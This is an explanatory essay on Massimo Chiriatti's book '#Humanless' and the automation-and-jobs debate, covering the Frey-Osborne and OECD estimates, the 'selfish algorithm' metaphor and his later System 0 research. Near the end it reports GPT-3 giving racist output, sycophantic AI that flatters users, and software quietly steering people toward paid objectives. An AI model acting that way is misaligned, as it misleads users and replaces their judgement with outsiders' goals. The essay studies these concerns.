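# Massimo Chiriatti's "#Humanless. L'algoritmo egoista" (2019): algorithms, automation and human work

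## The author, the book and the automation debate before 2019

*#Humanless. L'algoritmo egoista* ("The selfish algorithm") is a short Italian book about algorithms, automation and work by the technologist Massimo Chiriatti. Hoepli published it in 2019. Chiriatti asks what happens to people, especially workers, when software mediates most of what they do.

Chiriatti wrote the book for general readers. Hoepli's *#Humanless* page lists a 152-page paperback, 12 by 18 centimetres, at €14.90, and the chapter list on Hoepli's Italian page includes a glossary. The page count includes ten pages of front matter, according to newitalianbooks' English catalogue entry, *#Humanless* (2020). An audiobook with its own sound design followed, and BookBeat's *#Humanless* page offers it under the same description.

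Hoepli's author note describes Chiriatti as a technologist who worked with universities and consortia on training events about the digital economy and wrote mainly about innovation and the future of work. (The English version has "syndicates" for the Italian *consorzi*, but Chiriatti (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, refers to research consortia.) The note doesn't mention that he worked for IBM. Luiss' *Verbale dell’incontro del Corporate Digital tenutosi il giorno 27 novembre 2019* (2020), the minutes of a panel that Rome's Luiss University held with company managers, lists him as IBM Italia's chief technology officer for blockchain and digital currencies and leader of its university programmes. The university asked the panel what graduates in management and computer science should be able to do. Chiriatti said he preferred to talk of numbers and words rather than hard and soft skills, and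 that graduates needed both computer science and the ability to build relations with other people.

He was also one of 30 experts whom Italy's economic development ministry gathered to discuss blockchain. The Cryptonomist reported that he urged his fellow experts to work on the "why yes" first and leave the "why not" for later. *GPT-3* (Floridi and Chiriatti, 2020) still listed his affiliation as IBM Italia, and he moved to the computer maker Lenovo only in October 2021, according to his UNLEASH contributor profile, *Massimo Chiriatti*. He therefore wrote about the risks and benefits of algorithms while working for a company that sells them.

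### Five terms and a bread order

A supermarket that orders bread every evening is enough to explain the vocabulary of the book and of the debate around it.

An algorithm is a set of steps that turns an input into an output. The store manager could run one on paper by taking last Tuesday's bread sales, adding a tenth, and rounding up to a whole number of 20-loaf crates. If the shop sold 118 loaves last Tuesday, adding a tenth gives 129.8, so the manager would order 140.

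In machine learning, the computer finds that rule from data instead of a programmer writing it by hand. The programmer supplies three years of sales, with the weather and the public holidays, and a fitting procedure searches for the formula that would have predicted those sales best. Chiriatti mostly uses "algorithms" to mean software of this kind.

The objective is the quantity the system has to make as large or as small as possible, and somebody has to choose it. If the supermarket chain chooses to minimise unsold loaves, orders shrink and people who shop after work find an empty shelf. If it chooses to maximise sales, orders grow and more bread ends up in the bin. The software has no stake in either outcome, so the "selfish algorithm" of the subtitle is a figure of speech for software that behaves as if it served its own ends rather than the shoppers'.

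Suppose the system orders 180 loaves for a Tuesday when the old rule would have ordered 140. The manager looks for the reason and finds only several thousand fitted numbers, which no one could turn into an explanation. Such a system is called a black box because people can see its output but not the reasons for it. Hoepli's description calls the whole new "algorithmic world" a black box full of algorithms that have memorised our past.

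Displacement happens when people lose work because a machine takes over tasks they used to do. The stock clerk who spent an hour each evening on the bread order has lost that hour of work. Whether the clerk also loses the job depends on the other seven hours, and the two best-known estimates of the 2010s differed in how they accounted for those hours.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Labour economists had for some time held that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, but not in most other work. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane cited turning left across oncoming traffic as a task whose rules nobody was likely to discover. Six years later Google announced that it had self-driving cars. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) took this as a sign that computers were no longer limited to routine tasks, and tried to work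 out which tasks they still could not do.

Frey and Osborne combined employment figures for 702 occupations with O*NET, a US Labor Department database that describes occupations by their duties and the abilities they require. The 702 occupations covered about 138 million jobs, 97% of the total. With a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford, they read job descriptions and labelled by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

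Frey and Osborne needed a rule to get from 70 occupations to 702. They argued that three kinds of task would remain hard to automate for another decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and persuading other people. They used nine O*NET scores as proxies for these bottlenecks, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. A Gaussian process classifier, a type of statistical program, then learned from the labelled occupations which combinations of scores went with a label of 1. This is machine learning in the same sense as the bread order example, applied to occupations.

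For each occupation the classifier infers a hidden quantity *f*, a kind of automatability score, and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

The probability is 0.5 when *f* = 0 and passes 0.7 when *f* reaches about 0.85. Frey and Osborne classed occupations above 0.7 as high-risk and those below 0.3 as low-risk. By their count, 47% of US employment was at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office staff and production workers, and, less predictably, many sales and service workers, such as cashiers and telemarketers. Most managers, teachers and health workers were in the low-risk group. Risk fell steeply as wages and education rose.

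To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored 0.894, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This is a good score, but it shows only that the nine variables can reproduce the researchers' own judgements. It does not show whether machines could really do the jobs they had marked with a 1. Frey and Osborne did treat the labels as noisy and let the classifier correct odd ones, which helps with stray mistakes but not with a bias that all the labellers shared. *Behind the headline number*, a critical review of the study, finds its most serious problems in the labelling, because the choice of which occupations count as fully automatable was subjective. Lombardi and Macchi (2024), in *Lavoro e dinamica tecnologica*,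 report another criticism, that the number of experts who took part is unknown.

### How the same probabilities gave 9%

Other researchers soon applied the US probabilities to European occupations. They estimated that 35% of jobs were at risk of automation in Finland, 59% in Germany, and from 45% to more than 60% across Europe, with the south most exposed. These estimates assumed that everyone in an occupation, such as bookkeeping, does the same work, whether in different countries or in the same office.

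Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, dropped both assumptions. They used PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills that also asks people what they do at work, including how much they sell, negotiate, train others and use their hands. Their sample covered 21 OECD countries, including Italy and the United States.

Arntz and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities for occupations instead of making a new judgement about what machines could do. They assigned these probabilities to the American survey respondents by occupation, then ran a regression to find out how the probabilities varied with each person's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. Because the survey's occupation codes were coarse, each respondent matched several probabilities, and an iterative procedure gave the most weight to the one that fitted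 that respondent best. The resulting equation gives a score to each person instead of each occupation. Arntz and colleagues then applied the American equation to the other 20 countries.

With the same 70% cut-off, the estimated share of workers at high risk was 9% in the US and averaged 9% across the 21 countries. It was lowest in Korea and Estonia, at 6%, and was 10% in Italy and 12% in Germany and Austria. Arntz and colleagues' explanation is that people in occupations rated as high-risk spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only 24% of these clerks worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a probability of 92%, but only 4% of them worked with neither.

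Italians did fewer automatable tasks than Americans with the same level of education, which lowered Italy's share by 3.7 percentage points relative to the US. But a larger part of the Italian workforce had little education, which raised it by 4.4 points.

The 9% is less comforting than it looks because it depends on the 70 hand labels, so any mistakes in them carry over, and because it counts only workers above a fixed threshold. The average Italian worker scored 43%, so many workers not counted in the 9% still had a good deal of automatable work. Arntz and colleagues attribute the drop from 47% to differences in tasks, but the regression may also account for some of it, since a regression's predictions usually vary less than the values it is fitted to, and fewer of them then exceed the threshold.

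### One hundred clerks

A made-up case shows how the two methods can look at the same people and disagree. Take an occupation of 100 clerks. Twenty-four of them do nothing but ledgers and invoices, and software could do 90% of their work. The other 76 also keep ledgers, but spend most of the week with clients and colleagues, and software could do 40% of theirs. The official job description mentions ledgers and invoices and little else, so an expert who reads it gives the occupation a score of 90%. (The real studies estimate a probability and not a share of working time. The simplification does not affect the point.)

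| Clerks | Number | Work that software could do | At high risk, one score per occupation | At high risk, one score per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgers only | 24 | 90% | 24 | 24 |
| Ledgers and clients | 76 | 40% | 76 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 52% | 100 | 24 |

The first method counts all 100 clerks because the occupation as a whole scores above 70%, while the second counts 24. The first method can also undercount. If the expert had scored the occupation at 60%, it would have counted nobody and missed the 24 ledger clerks.

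Neither number is a forecast of how many clerks will lose their jobs. Software could take over 52% of the work in the table, the equivalent of 52 full-time posts. An employer could give the remaining work to 48 people and dismiss the rest, keep all 100 and have them see more clients, or decide not to buy the software because it costs more than the clerks.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they gave their time horizon only as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Their model left out cheap labour and new regulation, either of which could hold back automation. They also acknowledged that they did not capture variation within occupations, where a machine takes over one task and frees a person for another.

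Arntz and colleagues devoted much of their paper to explaining why jobs "at risk" of automation may not be lost. Firms adopt technology slowly. In a 2015 survey, only 18% of German firms were familiar with "Industrie 4.0", the government's programme for digital manufacturing, and 4% had started a project or were about to. Workers can also move to tasks that machines don't do. New technology creates demand for labour elsewhere too, and they cite an estimate that computerisation produced a net gain of 11.6 million jobs in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. They concluded that large job losses were unlikely and that the burden would fall on people with little education. In the US, 44% of workers with only lower secondary schooling were at high risk, compared with 1% or less of university graduates.

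### The argument in Italy

By 2018 both estimates had reached the Italian discussion, with some errors. Corò and Pejcic (2018), in *Cambiamento tecnologico e lavoro*, cite the 47% but add that only a small part of it concerns total replacement by machines, although Frey and Osborne had set out to estimate the chance of full automation. They also attribute the 9% to the G20 countries. Six years later, Lombardi and Macchi report 47% of employment as 47% of occupations. Their review also cites later estimates for Italy of 33% at risk when researchers score occupations and 18% when they score tasks. The task-based estimate uses a newer method than that of Arntz and colleagues. As in the US, the occupation-based estimate is higher, but the gap is much smaller.

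Corò and Pejcic were firmly optimistic. They called the idea that automation replaces work intuitive but wrong, and supported this with a sample of manufacturing firms in the Veneto region. Firms that used at least two new digital technologies, such as robots, 3D printing or cloud computing, had created 75% of the new jobs in the sample. This is limited evidence that the technologies created the jobs, because firms that are already growing may be the ones that can afford robots. The firms using these technologies also had more people leaving and, except among graduates, hired for shorter periods.

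Italian readers were worried about more than machines replacing workers. In *L'automazione della società e i suoi limiti*, a review essay from the last week of the year, Bonini (2019) noted how many books about automation had appeared recently. His account of the automation of work included machines directing human workers, as in Amazon's warehouses or in delivery apps where an algorithm manages the workers.

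Corò and Pejcic found that nearly all scholars agreed on one remedy, investment in training. According to Hoepli's description, Chiriatti starts from a similar premise, that investment in technology and training has always brought progress and jobs.

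## What the book argues about algorithms, people and work

That premise comes at the end of Hoepli's Italian description of Chiriatti's book, after several much larger claims about algorithms. No extract, review or interview from 2019 or 2020 seems to be openly available, so the main evidence of what he argues is this description, a shorter English one and the list of chapters. The book's reception is just as hard to trace. The newitalianbooks entry only repeats Hoepli's English text.

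The book has five chapters between its introduction and glossary: "Io, algoritmo" (I, algorithm), "L'uomo" (Man), "Uno contro l'altro" (One against the other), "Dove sta andando il lavoro" (Where work is going) and "Noi e lui insieme" (We and it together). The first title recalls *Io, robot*, the Italian title of Isaac Asimov's robot stories. The chapter titles introduce the algorithm and man, set them against each other, turn to work and end with cooperation. The algorithm is "I" in the first title and "it" in the last (or "him", since Italian *lui* can mean either), where "man" has become "we". The titles don't show which chapter makes which claim.

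### Seeing things through software first

According to Hoepli's description of Chiriatti's argument, whenever we have to do something, we have already seen it through software. Someone looking for a flat, a restaurant or a job, for example, usually sees a ranked list first, and its order affects what they look at next. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because people do some things without consulting software first, such as picking up a child who has fallen over. In Hoepli's description, algorithms also change how we perceive reality and are starting to guide us.

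Hoepli loosely describes the algorithms in the black box as having "memorised" our past. The bread-ordering system stores numbers fitted to old sales, not necessarily the sales themselves, but its predictions for Tuesdays still come only from past Tuesdays. If a school opens next door, the software will keep ordering as if the school weren't there until the new sales reach it.

Together the two claims imply a feedback loop, although Hoepli doesn't spell it out. Suppose two equally good job adverts compete for the top place on a website, and 70% of visitors click whichever comes first. Yesterday advert A happened to get 51 clicks and B 49, so the software puts A on top. Today 1,000 people visit, and A gets 700 clicks to B's 300. Anyone reading the data tomorrow will conclude that people prefer A by more than two to one, although the ranking produced most of the difference.

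The boldest claim is that AI will affect humanity far more than electricity did. Hoepli gives no measure or period for this comparison. One natural test is what people would lose if each technology disappeared, and by that test electricity clearly matters more, because AI runs on it. It would be fairer to compare how much each changed daily life in its first fifty years, but nobody could have done that in 2019.

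The Italian description continues, "Nothing will be as before." In the calmer English description, Hoepli promises no attempt to intimidate or delude readers, because the future of "artificial and augmented intelligence" is far from settled. (Augmented intelligence usually means software that helps people think instead of replacing them.) The two texts are compatible if Chiriatti is sure that the change will be large but unsure where it will lead. The Italian text supports this reading, since it says that we are happy about what the technology can do but have to work out its direction.

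### A package leaflet for algorithms

In its description of Chiriatti's book, Hoepli also asks where the *bugiardino* of algorithms is. *Bugiardino*, literally "little liar", is the everyday Italian name for the leaflet in a medicine box that lists uses, doses and side effects. According to the description, we need to weigh the risks and benefits of algorithms because they have a large impact on our lives.

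Hoepli doesn't say what the leaflet would contain. Software that ranks job applicants is a good test case. Blitz Quotidiano, drawing on a *New York Times* column by Claire Cain Miller, named several start-ups, including Gild, Entelo and Textio, that were trying to automate hiring because they believed software could do it more efficiently than a headhunter. On this view, rapport between interviewer and candidate interferes with hiring.

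The leaflet below is an illustration for an invented product, and none of it comes from the book.

| Part of a medicine leaflet | Entry for the ranking software |
|---|---|
| What it is for | Ranks applicants for office jobs by their predicted performance after one year. Not for promotions or dismissals. |
| Before you use it | Learned from 4,000 people hired between 2012 and 2018, few of them over 50. Do not use it for new kinds of job. |
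| How to use it | A recruiter reads every application near the cut-off and can overrule the ranking. |
| Possible side effects | The share of capable applicants it rejects, for each group of applicants. |
| Contents and maker | The data it uses, the objective, who chose the objective, and where to complain. |

The side effects are the hardest part to fill in. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them would do it well. The software shortlists 100 people, including 60 of the capable ones, while a random draw would have found about ten. But 50 of the capable applicants have unbroken careers and 50 have taken a year or more out, perhaps to look after a child. The software finds 40 of the first 50 and only 20 of the second. It misses 20% of capable people with unbroken careers and 60% of those with a gap, a difference that the overall figure of 60 doesn't show.

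An employer couldn't calculate these figures from its own records, because it doesn't see how the applicants it rejected would have performed. Someone would have to run a trial, for example by hiring a random sample of low-ranked applicants and following them for a year. Medicine leaflets can give frequencies for side effects because manufacturers test drugs on people before selling them. Without a similar trial, an algorithm's leaflet would be misleading.

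The comparison with medicine is useful because doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, and a leaflet could likewise describe what a black box does without explaining why. But rejected applicants would learn from it only how often the software makes mistakes, not why it ranked them low. Patients usually read the leaflet for a drug they take themselves, whereas employers decide whether to use hiring software and applicants suffer the harm. The leaflet's figures may also become outdated each time the vendor retrains the software on new data.

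### Genes, carriers and the word "selfish"

The book's subtitle, "L'algoritmo egoista", closely matches *Il gene egoista*, the Italian title of *The Selfish Gene*, which the biologist Richard Dawkins published in 1976. Dawkins (2026), in *O Gene Egoísta*, the Portuguese edition for the book's fiftieth anniversary, devotes the second chapter to replicators, meaning things that make copies of themselves. His argument runs as follows:

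1. Genes make copies of themselves, and the copies make further copies.
2. Copying is not perfect, so different variants of a gene appear.
3. Some variants leave more copies than others, partly because of what they do to the bodies that carry them.
4. Over many generations the variants that leave the most copies become common, whatever they do to their carriers.

A gene usually spreads by helping its carrier. A gene that makes a hare run faster leaves more copies because the hare lives long enough to breed. But a gene can also spread when it harms the animals that carry it. One of Dawkins's examples is a gene called *t* in mice. A gene variant that a male inherits from one parent normally ends up in half of his sperm, but *t* ends up in up to 95% of them. It can therefore spread through a population even though mice with two copies die young or are sterile. "Selfish" is shorthand for this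 effect and doesn't imply that genes have motives.

In *La tirannia dei replicatori egoisti*, Cozzolino (2026) recalls that Dawkins compared organisms to vehicles, and borrows the example of the lancet fluke from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This parasite gets into an ant's brain and drives the ant to its death, which benefits the parasite. Dennett wondered whether anything similar happens to people. Software that harms its users as it spreads would be one possible example.

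Chiriatti may have Dawkins in mind, but this is an inference. Hoepli's English description mentions the "fascinating perspective of biology algorithms" and past trends in organisms, but not Dawkins or genes. The inference is reasonable because other Italian writers had already applied biological ideas to technology. In his master's paper at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Tecnologie in evoluzione, Evoluzionismo tecnologico*, Solito de Solis (2016) asked whether Darwin's theory explains the evolution of technology. He moved from the selfish gene to the meme, Dawkins's term for a piece of culture that spreads by imitation, and then to a "tecnomeme". In *Ciclo della vita o delle macchine?*, Manzotti (2019) wrote that a new and equally autonomous cycle seemed to be forming beside the cycle of life.

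For the comparison to be more than a pun, something has to play the part of copying and something the part of selection. Imagine a news site that tests two versions of its recommendation software. Version A gets 11 clicks per 100 visits and version B gets 10. They start with equal traffic, and each week the site divides its visitors between them in proportion to the clicks each one earned the week before. After *n* weeks:

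traffic of A / traffic of B = (11/10)^n

After 10 weeks A has 72% of the traffic, and after 25 weeks 92%. Visits correspond to copies, clicks to reproductive success, and the programmers' edits to mutation. The formula has no term for the readers' interests, so A would still take over if it got its extra click with alarming headlines that people regret opening. An algorithm can be "selfish" in this limited sense without wanting anything.

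But nobody chooses the criterion in natural selection, whereas someone at the news site decided to count clicks. If the site instead counted the readers who renewed their subscriptions a year later, B might win, even if the code of both versions stayed the same. The algorithm is more like a dairy cow than a wild mouse, because a dairy cow's genes spread when farmers breed for milk.

### Who chooses the objective

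Critics who deny that algorithms are neutral, or that they act alone, have an obvious objection to the subtitle. Calling an algorithm "selfish" makes the software seem at fault and obscures the role of the firm that chose its objective. *Lavoro intelligente e potenza digitale*, a chapter from Firenze University Press, describes companies' habit of blaming the algorithm for their decisions and calls it buck-passing. The excuse is even weaker for some platforms mentioned in the same passage, which manage workers by algorithm and whose owners advertise AI but have very little of it.

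Others object to the idea of a world without people. Ciccarelli (2020), reviewing the sociologist Antonio Casilli's *Schiavi del clic* ("Click slaves") for the newspaper *Il Manifesto*, describes AI as dependent on the labour of millions of click workers and billions of platform users. He calls the "great replacement" of people by robots a lie that has been used to threaten workers since the nineteenth century. On this account "#Humanless" is the wrong word, because the humans are still there but out of sight. This corrects the idea that machines run by themselves, but it doesn't show that no one loses work. If the ordering software takes an hour of work a day from a stock clerk, the clerk doesn't get it back when someone elsewhere is paid to label the software's data.

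Part of the first objection can be answered from Hoepli's description of the book, in which the future is open, people have to find the direction, and Chiriatti puts people at the centre of economic and technical development. The call for a leaflet also assumes that somebody makes the product and can answer for it, which is hard to square with a belief that algorithms act alone. Ninja Marketing's *Manifesto dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, which Chiriatti later wrote with three co-authors, rejects that belief outright and says that a machine's only purpose is the one we give it.

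The word "we" is too broad. In the supermarket example, it covers the shoppers, the stock clerk and the chain's management, but only the management decides whether the software should minimise waste or maximise sales. Neither of Hoepli's descriptions mentions firms, owners or regulators. On the evidence available, Chiriatti holds people responsible for algorithms without saying which people, and does not answer the critics' point about who has the power to choose.

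### The premise about jobs

To support a hopeful view of AI, the premise from which Chiriatti starts needs some further steps, which Hoepli leaves unstated:

1. **Past pattern:** whenever people invested in technology and training, progress and jobs followed.
2. **Condition:** people will invest in both again.
3. **Likeness:** AI resembles earlier technologies in whatever made the pattern hold.
4. **Conclusion:** progress and jobs will follow again.

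This argument makes the book seem much more hopeful than its title, which suggests a world that has no use for people. The premise suggests that there will be work for people if they train, and the last chapter's title puts people and algorithms side by side. The later manifesto describes the kind of history Chiriatti relies on, in which machines on farms led to the growth of industry, automation in industry led to the growth of services, and automation in services is now creating new jobs.

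Even if this history is right, the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Employment in any line of work equals the amount people want done divided by the amount each worker does:

workers = total output / output per worker

Suppose 60 clerks in an office each handle 100 cases a month, 6,000 in all. New software raises each clerk's output to 150, so the office needs 9,000 cases to keep all 60 busy. If lower prices bring in only 7,200, it needs 48 clerks, and the other 12 have to find work elsewhere. In the past, demand often grew enough, in the same trade or in new ones, to employ people in this position, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it will again.

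If a nearby hospital had 12 vacancies that the clerks could fill after a course, the course would save them from unemployment, but without vacancies they would have a certificate and still no job. Investment in training therefore helps most when the economy is already creating jobs, which is part of what the premise is supposed to establish.

A second difficulty comes from Chiriatti's own position. If AI's impact will far exceed that of electricity and nothing will be as before, the history of earlier technologies is a weaker guide to its effects. The third step of the argument therefore needs a defence, and Hoepli's descriptions don't contain one. Working horses are the usual example of how predictions based on past technologies can fail. Railways replaced them on long journeys but created plenty of short-distance haulage for them, so a forecaster in 1890 could have concluded that new machines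 always mean more work for horses. Lorries and tractors then replaced them. Chiriatti's best reply would be to point to "training", since people, unlike horses, could learn to operate the new machines. That reply holds for as long as people can learn to do things that machines can't do more cheaply.

The condition also makes the premise hard to test. If employment falls after a wave of automation, a defender can always say that the country didn't invest enough in training. To rule this out, Chiriatti would have to say beforehand how much training is enough, who should pay for it, and how many years may pass before the jobs appear. Hoepli's wording of the premise specifies none of this. The delay also matters to older workers, such as a clerk of 58, who may not have many years to wait.

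## How Chiriatti developed the argument, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, a year after the book, Chiriatti turned from algorithms in general to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. It continued a given text, the prompt, with words that were statistically likely to come next. Floridi and Chiriatti tried it and thought it wrote better than many people. They had it continue the first sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished novel, and four lines of a Dante sonnet, and they found its Italian impressive for a program trained mostly on English.

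They then gave GPT-3 three tests. It solved x + 4 = 10, but for x + 40000 = 100000 it gave 50000 instead of 60000. It produced irrelevant text when asked how many feet fit in a shoe, and racist comments when asked what it thought about black people. They concluded that GPT-3 was an extraordinary piece of technology, but about as intelligent and conscious as an old typewriter. Models have since improved so much that Wharton Executive Education (2026), which trains managers, treats AI as more accurate than human judgement in some well-defined tasks.

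The paper's reasoning has held up better than its tests. If a robot mower and a woman called Alice can both cut a lawn, nobody can tell from the lawn which of them did it. Floridi and Chiriatti thought the same was true of answers to sums and factual questions, but that a question about shoes could still expose a machine because answering it took some understanding. They expected that this might change. They also held that a machine that fails such a test isn't intelligent, but that passing doesn't prove intelligence, so even a perfect score would not have changed their typewriter verdict.

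For workers, what the software can produce matters more than whether it has a mind. Floridi and Chiriatti noted that Microsoft had just announced that it would replace dozens of journalists with software, and they predicted less work for writers. Those who remained would need to be good at "prompt & collate", meaning writing instructions for the model and combining what it returned. Floridi and Chiriatti stressed that these new jobs would still take a lot of brain power. This view keeps the hopeful side of the 2019 book, in which people learn to work with the machine, but they did not estimate how many such jobs there would be.

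### Tools that learn their own rules

Chiriatti's next book came out in 2021. In a bookseller's description of Chiriatti's *Incoscienza artificiale* ("Artificial unconsciousness"), machines merely execute instructions that people give them as numbers and formulas. His English essay of the same name is more careful. There Chiriatti, in *Artificial unconsciousness*, sorts tools into three levels:

- Simple tools, such as a hammer or scissors, extend what our hands can do.
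- Automatic tools, such as a conventional computer program, apply rules that people have entered.
- Autonomous tools, such as AI, apply rules that they have derived from data.

The supermarket's bread order illustrates all three. A manager with a pencil uses a simple tool, a spreadsheet that adds a tenth to last Tuesday's sales is automatic, and the program fitted to three years of sales is autonomous. The bookseller's phrase about executing instructions describes the spreadsheet well but the fitted program badly, because nobody wrote the rule that makes the program order 180 loaves. Chiriatti concedes this, writing that if such machines asked us where they came from, we could show them no code that explained them.

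He insists, however, that people set the goals of autonomous tools, and the tools find a way to reach them. The "selfish algorithm" of the 2019 book's title would contradict this if taken literally.

This argument combines a factual claim, that AI pursues only the goals people give it, with a moral one, that people ought to decide what AI is for because goals express values. The moral claim doesn't depend on the factual one. If a system pursued something nobody had asked for, people would have reason to take more care over its goals. The factual claim is also easy to overstate, because people can set a goal and still not get what they wanted. For example, a supermarket chain that uses AI to minimise unsold loaves could end up with empty shelves.

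In the essay, Chiriatti also brings back the package leaflet in a different form. He wants the makers of a system to document its design, its data and how it learns before anyone uses it. The essay is also more political than Hoepli's descriptions of the 2019 book. He writes that when someone has already decided for us, who had the power to decide is a political question, and he warns against monopolies. But he still leaves the response to a broad "we", saying that citizens must share out the benefits and control the risks.

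### What the Chinese room can settle

Chiriatti uses a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle to argue that AI lacks understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a complete set of instructions for answering questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions to match symbols with other symbols, then passes the answers outside. People there think someone in the room knows Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols isn't enough for understanding. Chiriatti says that computers likewise transform one set of symbols into another without knowing what either means.

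Searle's critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute. Better software won't settle it either, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect. For the same reason, the thought experiment can't show that machines will perform badly.

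Chiriatti sometimes treats the claim that machines don't understand as if it could show what they are unable to do. He writes that machines can't have common sense, and gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a snowman for a person standing by the road. This is a claim about what machines can do, and anyone can test it by driving the car past many snowmen. If the car distinguishes them from pedestrians every time, he is wrong about its performance, but he could still be right that it doesn't understand what it sees.

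Whether AI displaces workers depends on how well it performs. A company that needs a manual translated will buy a machine translation if it is good and cheap, whether or not the software understands the text. So translators could lose work to AI even if "artificial unconsciousness" is an accurate name for it.

### A layer before intuition

The essay's most influential idea, System 0, concerns the people who use the software. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described two ways of thinking, the fast and intuitive System 1 and the slow and deliberate System 2. Chiriatti adds System 0, which is any software that stands between us and reality and presents a particular version of it. He had already claimed in the 2019 book that we see things through software before we act, and System 0 makes that claim part of a theory of how people decide.

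The psychologist Giuseppe Riva, who later wrote about System 0 with Chiriatti, noticed the effect while looking for dinner in Los Angeles. According to Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*, he and a colleague both opened Google Maps and saw very different lists of restaurants. The process behind such a list has five steps:

1. The app records what a person has searched for and chosen before.
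2. From these records it predicts which restaurants will suit her, and displays those.
3. Her System 1 reacts to the photographs.
4. If she is still undecided, her System 2 compares prices and reviews.
5. Her choice goes into the records and affects the next list.

If there are 200 restaurants within reach and the screen shows eight, she will find only the best of the eight, however carefully she reasons. The other 192 never reach either system unless she goes looking for them, so advice to "think harder" doesn't fully solve the problem.

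In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) brought the idea to psychologists. They made a stronger claim than the essay had, that AI systems taken together form a distinct psychological system. They chose the number 0 because this layer lies beneath Systems 1 and 2 and prepares their inputs. In a popular article, *AI Is Changing the Way We Think*, Riva and Chiriatti (2024) warned of recommendations that narrow what people see, skills that fade without practice, and a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can fully answer for a decision that a person and a program made together. According to SciTechDaily's *AI's Next Frontier*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues proposed transparency, accountability and digital literacy as remedies.

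Some researchers dispute that this layer belongs to the mind. The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson told Communications of the ACM that he would prefer a name like "System Beta", since the software works outside human cognition. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger proposed asking what would change if a system were taken away. People without System 2 would have a different kind of mind, but he doubted that people who don't use ChatGPT are fundamentally different from those who do.

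Chiriatti's group has since pointed to research on satellite navigation, in which habitual users became disoriented without the app and were worse at finding their own way. This shows dependence and perhaps the loss of a skill, but not that the app is part of the mind, just as getting out of breath on the stairs after always taking the lift doesn't show that the lift is part of the body. The practical worry remains, because the eight restaurants limit the choice whether the map is inside or outside the mind.

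### Seven proposals and a darker diagnosis

Chiriatti, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *System 0*, asked how AI could extend thinking without weakening it. They were especially concerned about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with the user, and about the way AI can amplify people's biases. They made seven proposals:

- Give help in a way that makes users progressively more independent.
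- Divide tasks between people and AI according to what each does better.
- Build in some disagreement, so that the system challenges users instead of flattering them.
- Let users understand and direct the influence that AI has on them.
- Spread expertise beyond the specialists who now hold it.
- Attend to the social and emotional side of mental work.
- Manage how the relationship between a person and an AI system changes over time.

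A maths tutor built on the first proposal might show a pupil full solutions in September and only hints by March. The proposal is sensible, but many companies earn more the longer people use their software, so they have little reason to help people need it less.

That conflict is central to the latest version of the theory. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) describe "cognitive colonization", in which objectives designed by outsiders become part of how a person thinks. They set four conditions for it: the person relies on the system so habitually that she takes its results for her own judgements; outsiders set what it optimises; she can't see those objectives while using it; and she wouldn't endorse its results if she thought them over. The map meets the first condition when she treats its route as simply "the way". It would meet all four if it also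 steered her, without her knowledge, past shops that had paid for the traffic, and she would object if she found out.

Their best evidence for the first condition is an experiment by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute. Participants made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI system, and kept making its errors after they lost access to it. This doesn't show that the software had become part of anyone's mind, because a trainee can also pick up lasting errors from a bad teacher. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues respond by citing other research, in which AI amplified people's biases more than other people did. They still present colonization as a theoretical construct, and don't claim to have isolated it in an experiment.

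Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also distinguish colonization from "cognitive surrender", Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer without checking it. In Shaw and Nave's three experiments, most participants who consulted AI accepted its answers even when these were wrong. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues see cognitive surrender as ordinary deference, like trusting a confident doctor, and the remedy as more checking. They consider colonization harder to resist because the person doesn't notice an outside authority to check.

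Unlike the earlier work, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues' argument doesn't rely on Searle's Chinese room. They still find it reasonable to say that AI doesn't understand anything, but they set that question aside. They also say whose interests the software serves, namely those of the companies that design it, mostly to keep people engaged. This is much closer to what critics of the phrase "selfish algorithm" had wanted than the 2019 subtitle was. Chiriatti is one of four authors, so it is uncertain how much of this is his own contribution.

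### From training to the authority to disagree

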